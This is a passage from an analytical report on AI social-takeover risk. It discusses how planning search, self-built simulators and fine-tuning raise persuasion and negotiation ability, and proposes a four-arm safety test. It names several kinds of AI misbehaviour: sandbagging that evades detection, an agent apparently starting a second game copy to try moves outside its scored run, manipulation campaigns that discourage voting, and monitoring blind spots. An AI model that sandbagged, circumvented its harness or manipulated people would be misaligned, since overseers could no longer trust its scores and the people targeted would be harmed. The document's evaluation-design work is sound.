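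Coalitions are harder because each member's choice depends on the others. Ten possible allies can form 1,023 groups, and someone who would join a group of eight may refuse to join a group of two. Models handle some of this in the Blood on the Clocktower games, but those players can't leave the game or get legal help, and they all know the rules.

Staying consistent mainly requires memory. If an agent tells 20 contacts 20 different stories, 190 pairs of people could compare them. If each pair independently had a 1 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one pair did would be 85 percent. The agent could avoid most of this risk by telling everyone the same story and keeping good notes, neither of which requires search.

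A planner could simulate other AI systems better than any other counterpart. An agent dealing with a copy of itself can run another copy and see how it responds, although the result will be inexact if the copies have different instructions or memories. An agent could also practice on a private copy of another widely used model, much as Piche and colleagues' agent learned to exploit a frozen model. Evidence of AI systems colluding on their own initiative is still limited, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

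### How far persuasion could go

One argument for taking social takeover seriously is that an AI assistant could gain influence through time spent with its user rather than through eloquence. Friends and partners probably influence people more than strangers do, largely because they spend so much time together, and an assistant could spend as much. If its advice keeps proving right on matters the user can check, the user may start to trust it on matters they can't. The developer could train for this kind of influence by using people's opinions a few days later as the reward. This is much easier than training a model to act in the world for years, so strong persuasion could arrive before strong long-term planning.

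Skeptics reply that people are hard to manipulate. People who were easily talked into acting against their own interests would have fared badly throughout human history, so evolution should have left us wary of parties we have no reason to trust. In the experiments described earlier, the effects of a single conversation were modest and mostly faded within months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it. Outside experiments, people also risk more by changing their minds, and they hear competing views. Institutions are another check, because a persuaded minister still faces courts, auditors and rivals.

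These replies are strong against the idea that an AI could talk a whole population into submission, but weaker if persuading a few people is enough. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay that replies to the skeptics, argues that the leaders of AI companies would be the first and most obvious targets, and that persuasion good enough to work on them would make much subtler scenarios possible. It also suggests that these leaders are unusually receptive because their careers have selected for people who expect AI to turn out well. That last point is speculation, and they also have security staff, colleagues who disagree with them and long experience of being lobbied.

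Automation could also mean that a takeover requires persuading fewer people. A coup normally fails if enough soldiers and officials refuse to cooperate. If AI systems did those jobs, the plotters would need cooperation only from the people who control the systems, or from the systems themselves. The checks between institutions would weaken too if a ministry and its auditor relied on the same model for advice. An AI system with permission to make payments or change code can do so without persuading anyone.

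The tasks that matter most for takeover are probably maintaining long relationships with a few well-placed people and dealing with institutions and other AI systems. There is much less evidence on these than on changing a stranger's opinion in ten minutes.

### A model alone, or a planner built by people

A system could acquire the necessary planning skill in three ways. The simplest is to use a single model that plans in its weights or written reasoning. That model may still simulate events in words. For example, the agent in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) uses one language model to predict, in ordinary sentences, the next state and reward for each action it considers.

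In the next route, people build a hybrid system, and the part they add can be very small. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests Jev, a model that rates listed options in a single call without writing any reasoning. In the test games, two players, Row and Column, simultaneously choose one of three actions each.

In one game, Column's best action is Z whatever Row does. Against Z, Row earns 83 from action B and 62 from C, but C has the higher average across all of Column's actions, 77.7 compared with B's 46.3. Jev gave C a probability of 79 percent, as if Column would choose at random. When the prompt stated that Column would play Z, Jev gave B 96 percent.

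Across 90 games with this kind of trap, Jev chose correctly 33 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing. But when the researchers asked it in a separate call what Column would do, it was usually right. A short program that asked for this prediction and then put it into the prompt for a second call raised accuracy to 94 percent. Telling Jev to reason about Column within a single call barely helped. The result shows that splitting a task into two calls can reveal a skill that the model doesn't use in one. A reasoning model may not need the program, though, because it can write the prediction down before it chooses.

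A second model can also serve as the simulator. *CivWorldBench* (2026) describes a strategy game in which an agent asked another language model to forecast the results of its plan. The agent then bought musketeers and moved a unit to a threatened city. Over four runs of each plan, the revised version scored an average of 22 points higher than the original after 20 turns and saved two more cities. The city that received the unit survived in three of the four runs, but in none when the agent kept its original plan or reviewed it without the other model. The forecast was far too optimistic about the original plan, predicting scores of 132 to 174 when the actual scores were 83 to 111. This is a single case, but it shows that an agent can find a serious weakness in its plan even with an inaccurate simulator.

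### A model that builds its own planner

In the third route, one model writes its own simulator, runs copies of itself as counterparts and keeps notes between sessions. The clearest 2026 evidence comes from puzzles. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) had an OpenAI coding agent play the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which players must discover each game's rules and goal themselves.

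One version of the agent had to keep written notes about the rules. Another also had to write a program that simulated the game and a planner that used it. The most demanding version had to simplify its program regularly and test it by replaying every recorded move. If the simulated screen differed from the real one in even one cell, the agent knew it had misunderstood something.

The scores combine levels completed with how few actions the agent needed, compared with people.

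| Model and reasoning effort | Notes only | Own simulator and planner | The same, simplified and tested by replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 74.8 |

Requiring a simulator without the replay test lowered the score in three of the four settings. The full set of requirements always helped, although at extra-high effort their advantage shrank from 13.1 points with GPT-5.4 to 2.3 with GPT-5.5. This trend is uncertain because the advantage grew slightly at high effort and each figure comes from a single run through the games. With the later GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the version that only had to keep notes completed every level and used 41 percent fewer actions than people.

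With the stronger model, the instruction to build a lasting simulator became unnecessary. The notes-only agent could still write and run small programs at any time, so it may have done some of its planning in code.

The third route therefore blurs the dispute over external planners. A program that simulates the game lies outside the model's written reasoning, so a model that performs better with it still benefits from an external planner. But no person designed the program, so those who expect a single model to suffice are also right in a practical sense. The useful question is then whether a model can build a good enough planner for the task and recognize when it needs one.

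The agents may also find simulators that nobody meant to give them. During Rodionov's earlier experiments, an agent apparently started a second copy of the game, where it could try out moves without affecting its score. Rodionov has since blocked this. The runs also show how quickly agents have become able to handle long tasks. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that agents still failed reliably on longer tasks. By July, Rodionov's agents spent a median of almost four and a half hours per game.

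The published examples are puzzles and strategy games. None shows agents rehearsing conversations against copies of themselves unprompted. Such rehearsal would avoid one weakness of a search inside a single query, because a copy playing the seller wouldn't have to know the buyer's secret limit. But it would lack the exact replay test, because a person can answer the same message in many ways. A mismatch between a simulated reply and a real one therefore doesn't prove the simulator wrong. Copies of an assistant may also be more polite and forthcoming than the people they stand in for, as the simulated customers were.

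### The price of fifty extra calls

Suppose a planner drafts five candidate messages and simulates ten turns after each. It needs 5 × 10 = 50 extra model calls before it sends one message, plus a few to draft and compare the candidates. The prices Rodionov used for GPT-5.5 work out at $30 per million tokens written and $5 per million tokens read. If each call reads 4,000 tokens and writes 200, the cost is

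writing: 50 × 200 × $30 / 1,000,000 = $0.30

reading: 50 × 4,000 × $5 / 1,000,000 = $1.00

The search therefore adds $1.30 to a message that would otherwise cost about 2.6 cents. Reusing stored input costs a tenth as much as reading it again, which could cut the total to $0.40. If each simulated speaker also wrote 2,000 tokens of private reasoning, the total would rise to $4.30. Even with the five simulations running in parallel, ten turns at three seconds each take half a minute, a delay that might seem odd in a live chat but not in an email.

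Searching before every message, at ten messages a day for six months, would cost about $2,300 per person. That is trivial for influencing one senior official, but influencing a million people this way would cost $2.3 billion. Cost therefore limits mass persuasion much more than it limits takeover scenarios that depend on a few well-placed people. An agent could also save most of the money by searching only before important messages.

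| | Single model | Hybrid built by people | Model that builds its own planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computing per move | None beyond its own reasoning | Almost none for a solver, about 50 calls for this search | Little once a simulator exists in code, about 50 calls if copies play the counterparts |
| Simulator | Usually needed for training | Needed during use for search | The model makes or finds one |
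| How it spreads | With the model | As software that others can copy and adapt | With the model, wherever it has suitable tools and storage |
| What the model's developer can see | Outputs and any written reasoning | Queries to its service, but not the outside planner | Queries, plus scripts and notes if it hosts the workspace |

The last row assumes that the model runs on its developer's own service. Even there, fifty short role-played negotiations may look like ordinary testing or customer-service training. A planner that the model writes leaves more traces than a plan in its weights, since the planner's files and programs can show what the model was trying to predict. But operators may not know to look for a planner that a model builds in the middle of a task, whereas people who build a hybrid know that it contains one.

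## Whether safety tests must include models combined with search

The elicitation gap, which the first section introduced, can be expressed as a difference between two success rates:

elicitation gap = success with the best additions someone could realistically make − success in the test

Suppose a company treats a model as dangerous if it succeeds in more than half of a set of difficult negotiations. Tested without search, the model succeeds in 40 percent, so the company releases it. If adding a search program would have raised that to 55 percent, the company should have held the model back under its own rule.

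Refusals also widen the gap, because a model that refuses to manipulate people scores low even if it has the skill. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag undetected in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring. Some additions make a model perform worse, as the planning prompts described earlier did for several negotiators. A tester should therefore try several setups and use the best result, not the average.

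### Rules on manipulation

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a voluntary way to comply with it. According to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show compliance by other means, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026.

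ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the four risks to which the Code gives particular attention: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Developers who sign must also write scenarios for how each risk could arise in practice, and these could determine whether anyone tests a model combined with search. A developer has a reason to test that combination if a scenario includes a user attaching a search program to the model, but testing the model alone may look sufficient if the user only types requests. Practice still seems unsettled, since CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of signatory companies spent part of its third meeting on how to identify manipulation scenarios.

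The experts who chaired the drafting expected the Code's safety rules to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act. Someone who adds a planner to another company's model is unlikely to be among them, so the model's developer is the only party likely to test the combination.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a capability level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, in ways reasonably expected to result in severe harm. The company calls the level exploratory. In its tests, it will "seek to apply" extra computation, scaffolding (software that gives a model tools or calls it repeatedly) and other additions to assess the systems that people are likely to build with the model. The company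 would therefore aim to test a model combined with search if it expects someone to build one, but the framework does not firmly require this.

Google DeepMind also classes manipulation as a way people misuse models. Its level for models that might undermine human control covers stealth and situational awareness. A model that manipulated people for its own purposes would not clearly fall under either.

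OpenAI has the most explicit rule on elicitation, but the rule doesn't cover persuasion. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tests of the most closely watched risks, called tracked categories, should approximate everything an adversary could get out of a model. The company uses the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available. It also fine-tunes the model (trains it further) if it plans to release the weights. A search planner is a scaffold, so the rule would require testing the model with one if persuasion were a tracked category.

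Persuasion was a tracked category in the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in 2023. OpenAI removed it in April 2025, saying that persuasion doesn't meet its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It added that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion had not even become a research category, the framework's second tier. The research category for long-range autonomy does cover part of persuasion, since it includes tricking people when an attack depends on it.

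Fortune (2025) quotes another critic, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, who objected that the new version of the framework no longer requires tests of fine-tuned models. The framework still requires them for models whose weights OpenAI will release. But a model fine-tuned from one below the danger threshold ordinarily needs no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to think it has become much more capable. There is such a reason for bargaining, because training on outcomes made some small models much better at negotiating.

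OpenAI (2026) again lists harmful manipulation as a risk in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to show how the company meets European and Californian law. The document defines risk tiers for the other three risks but not for manipulation, which OpenAI argues may be better handled by monitoring after release than by tests beforehand. The argument has some force, because an influence campaign needs accounts, audiences and outlets that a test of the model alone cannot reproduce, and OpenAI did find the Russian and Iranian campaigns while its model was in use. But as described earlier, monitoring misses outside planners and models that people run themselves.

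The rules may change again. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework*. It did so because of Astra's hacking ability and because, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports, another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The announcement covers monitoring, alignment and security but doesn't mention persuasion.

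### Manipulation tests in 2026

Anthropic has two relevant policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy and its Frontier Compliance Framework, and measures manipulation against tiered thresholds. Its main test first appeared in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, and *Agentic Influence Campaigns* describes how it works. The model must run a whole campaign with the tools of a mock social media platform, where moderation and opposing users get in its way. In one scenario, the campaign uses fake grassroots accounts to discourage people from voting. Anthropic runs the test on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has had less training to avoid harm, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.

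Scores have risen during the year. According to a secondhand summary, InstantWiki's *The Claude Fable*, Claude Mythos 5 did not reach the Tier 2 threshold in June. Anthropic reported in July that Claude Opus 5 was well below what an autonomous influence operation would require, and in September that Claude Mythos 5.1 had scored within the Tier 2 range. It cautioned that the targets were simulated and that the test appeared saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the top to be informative. The test was still in use in November, since *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on influence campaigns in the next model's card.

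These tests are known to give models tools and remove their refusals, but they aren't known to add search over simulated replies or practice at the task itself. A helpful-only model doesn't refuse to manipulate people, but it hasn't been trained on whether its attempts work. A saturated test also couldn't measure what search adds, because scores have no room to improve.

OpenAI gives persuasion less prominence. None of the seven points it lists as most important for Astra's safety is about persuasion or negotiation, although the company may still have tested them.

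Google DeepMind tests manipulation on people, according to a representative in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), and it published the method in March (Google DeepMind, 2026). Researchers record each participant's attitude, then randomly assign participants to a baseline without AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model without such instructions. Afterward they measure attitudes and behavior. They track both how often the model tries to manipulate participants and how well it succeeds. Using real participants removes the largest weakness of Anthropic's test, but the conditions vary the model's instructions, not its ability to plan.

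### Arguments over a hybrid requirement

The main argument for testing models combined with search is that search has produced measurable gains in bargaining. Skeptics can reply that those gains came from 2025 models and that nobody measured search with thinking switched on. That is a good reason not to assume a large gap between current models with and without search, but the size of the gap is unknown, which is a reason to run the test.

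Search is also easy to add to a model because it requires no training. But the resulting planner may not work well on people, so a developer that tested models combined with search only against other language models could overstate the danger.

Determined users might combine models with search whether or not developers test that combination. The known influence campaigns offer little evidence for this, but OpenAI could observe only part of what the operators did. A safety test's conclusions also have to hold for as long as the model is available, which is indefinitely if its weights are open.

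The simplest objection to including search is its cost. At the previous section's estimate of $1.30 per message, search adds $6.50 to a five-message negotiation, or $1,300 to 200 negotiations. Human participants would probably cost more, and a serious test of the model without search needs them too.

A harder objection is that no test can cover every possible planner. A developer could instead choose one reference design, publish it, and treat the result as a lower bound. If that design didn't help, others still might. OpenAI has the same problem with its rule about the best available scaffolds, so it watches for new techniques and reassesses its tests when they appear.

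Many planners also work in only one game. GRAIL needs the exact number of liars in the game, and a price solver can't be used in a conversation where no price is being negotiated. Search with a simulated counterpart transfers more easily to new situations, since it needs only a description of the situation and a model to play the other side.

The best-supported objection is that planners may matter less as models improve. Planning prompts had no measurable effect on the four best negotiators in *PieArena*, and at the highest effort setting, the benefit of Rodionov's required simulator shrank from one model version to the next. If the trend continues, a permanent testing requirement would waste effort. But a developer can confirm the trend only by continuing to measure it. The requirement could lapse after two generations of models show no gain from planners, and resume if someone publishes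 a better planner.

Requiring one test per generation of models, using one published search design, therefore seems easier to defend than a broader requirement or none. The test without search should also give models a workspace for running code. Some models can now write their own simulators, so a test without that workspace may understate what they can do even without a planner built by people.

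### A test with four arms

A developer could measure the gap by testing four versions of the same model. All four should use a variant that doesn't refuse.

| Arm | What the model gets | Computing budget |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Normal settings, one reply per turn | Whatever it uses |
| High effort | Longer reasoning and a choice among its own drafts | As much per game as the search arm |
| Search | Five strategies per turn, each played out against a simulated counterpart | A fixed amount per game |
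| Fine-tuned | Practice on whole negotiations before the test | A fixed training budget, then the plain arm's cost per game |

The task could be a negotiation over several terms. Researchers would set a share of the value in advance, and the model would win if it secured that share. Failed talks should count as losses, because leaving them out made the results of several studies described earlier look better. The task should be hard enough that the plain model wins only about 40 percent of the time, which leaves room to see an improvement.

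More reasoning isn't always better, so the researchers should choose the effort level in practice games first. Anthropic noted in a correction to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 that the model had done best at high effort, not maximum effort, on Vending-Bench, a test of running a simulated vending-machine business.

Training is hard to fit into a common budget because most of its cost comes before the test. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained their buyer on about 31,000 negotiations. With ten messages per negotiation at 2.6 cents per message, a similar run would cost about $8,000, plus the cost of updating the weights. Search costs $6.50 per game, so it would be cheaper for someone planning fewer than about 1,200 negotiations, while training would be cheaper for someone planning many more. If training had to fit within the test budget, search would have an advantage, because the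 money needed to search in 200 games would pay for only 5,000 practice negotiations. The developer should report the training budget separately and keep it the same for each model.

The counterparts have to be new to every arm. They should come from developers whose models were not used to train the fine-tuned arm or to simulate the counterpart in the search arm, so that neither arm benefits from familiarity.

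The number of games depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. For a rise from a win rate of p₁ to p₂, the usual approximation is

games per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise. For a rise from 40 to 55 percent, this gives

7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.0225 ≈ 170

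The test needs about 170 games per arm, or 680 in all. Comparing three arms with the plain model creates three chances of a false alarm. A standard correction raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.39, which increases the requirement to about 230 games per arm, or 920 in all.

These figures assume that every game is independent. If each model counterpart plays ten games in an arm, results against the same counterpart will be correlated, because some counterparts are tougher than others. A correlation of only 0.05 multiplies the number of games needed by 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, to about 330 per arm.

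The study needs a separate sample of people, because results against simulated users can be misleading in either direction. About 230 people could each play one game in each arm, in random order and with different private priorities each time. Skilled human negotiators could provide a baseline without AI, as in Google DeepMind's method. Participants should learn afterward what the study was testing.

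The safety decision should rest on the test setup that performs best and allow for its margin of error. If the model combined with search wins 55 percent of 230 games, the margin is about 6 percentage points either way, so a company whose danger threshold is 60 percent could not rule out that the model had crossed it.

### Fine-tuning may be the larger omission

A safety test that omits fine-tuning may understate a model's ability more than one that omits search. Search can only choose among the moves the model proposes. The untrained buyer that Hua, Huang and colleagues studied almost never opened with a low offer, so a search over its usual drafts would seldom have had one to pick. Training changes which moves the model proposes. Training also uses what counterparts did, whereas search relies on a prediction of what they will do.

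Fine-tuning may also counter sandbagging. A model that is holding back could propose weak moves to a search program and simulate the replies badly. Fine-tuning rewards success, which pushes the model to use the skill it has, but it can't reinforce a skill that the model never shows during training.

Published scores can't prove that training adds more than search, though the largest gain came from training. Depending on the training study, training adds several times as much as search or slightly less. Training raised the average reward of Liu, Chen and colleagues' buyer by 0.75 on a scale that ends at 1, while search gained Liu, Wang and colleagues' Qwen3 buyer about 0.10 of the surplus. However, the two studies used different models, games and counterparts, and the trained buyer had started near zero, so it had almost the whole scale left to gain. In Tabacof and Joglekar's contract negotiations,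 training raised the scores of the four model sizes by only 0.04 to 0.09 at the better of the two main learning rates.

Settling this requires testing both methods on the same model, which takes more games than testing whether either method works. If search won 55 percent of games and the fine-tuned model won 62 percent, confirming the difference would take about 770 games per arm. Testing whether a fine-tuned model still benefits from search would also require a fifth arm that combines the two.

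Anyone who can query a closed model can add search to it, but fine-tuning requires the weights or a service that trains the model on request. If a closed model has no such service, testing it with search is the better way to estimate what outside users could do. Tests of a fine-tuned version show what could be done by the developer, a user of open weights, or someone who stole the weights.

Google DeepMind recommends its lowest listed security level for protecting the weights of models that reach the manipulation threshold, partly because it expects the harm to develop slowly and society to be able to defend itself. Someone who stole the weights could train the model further, so a company needs the test results for a fine-tuned version before it can judge whether that level is enough.
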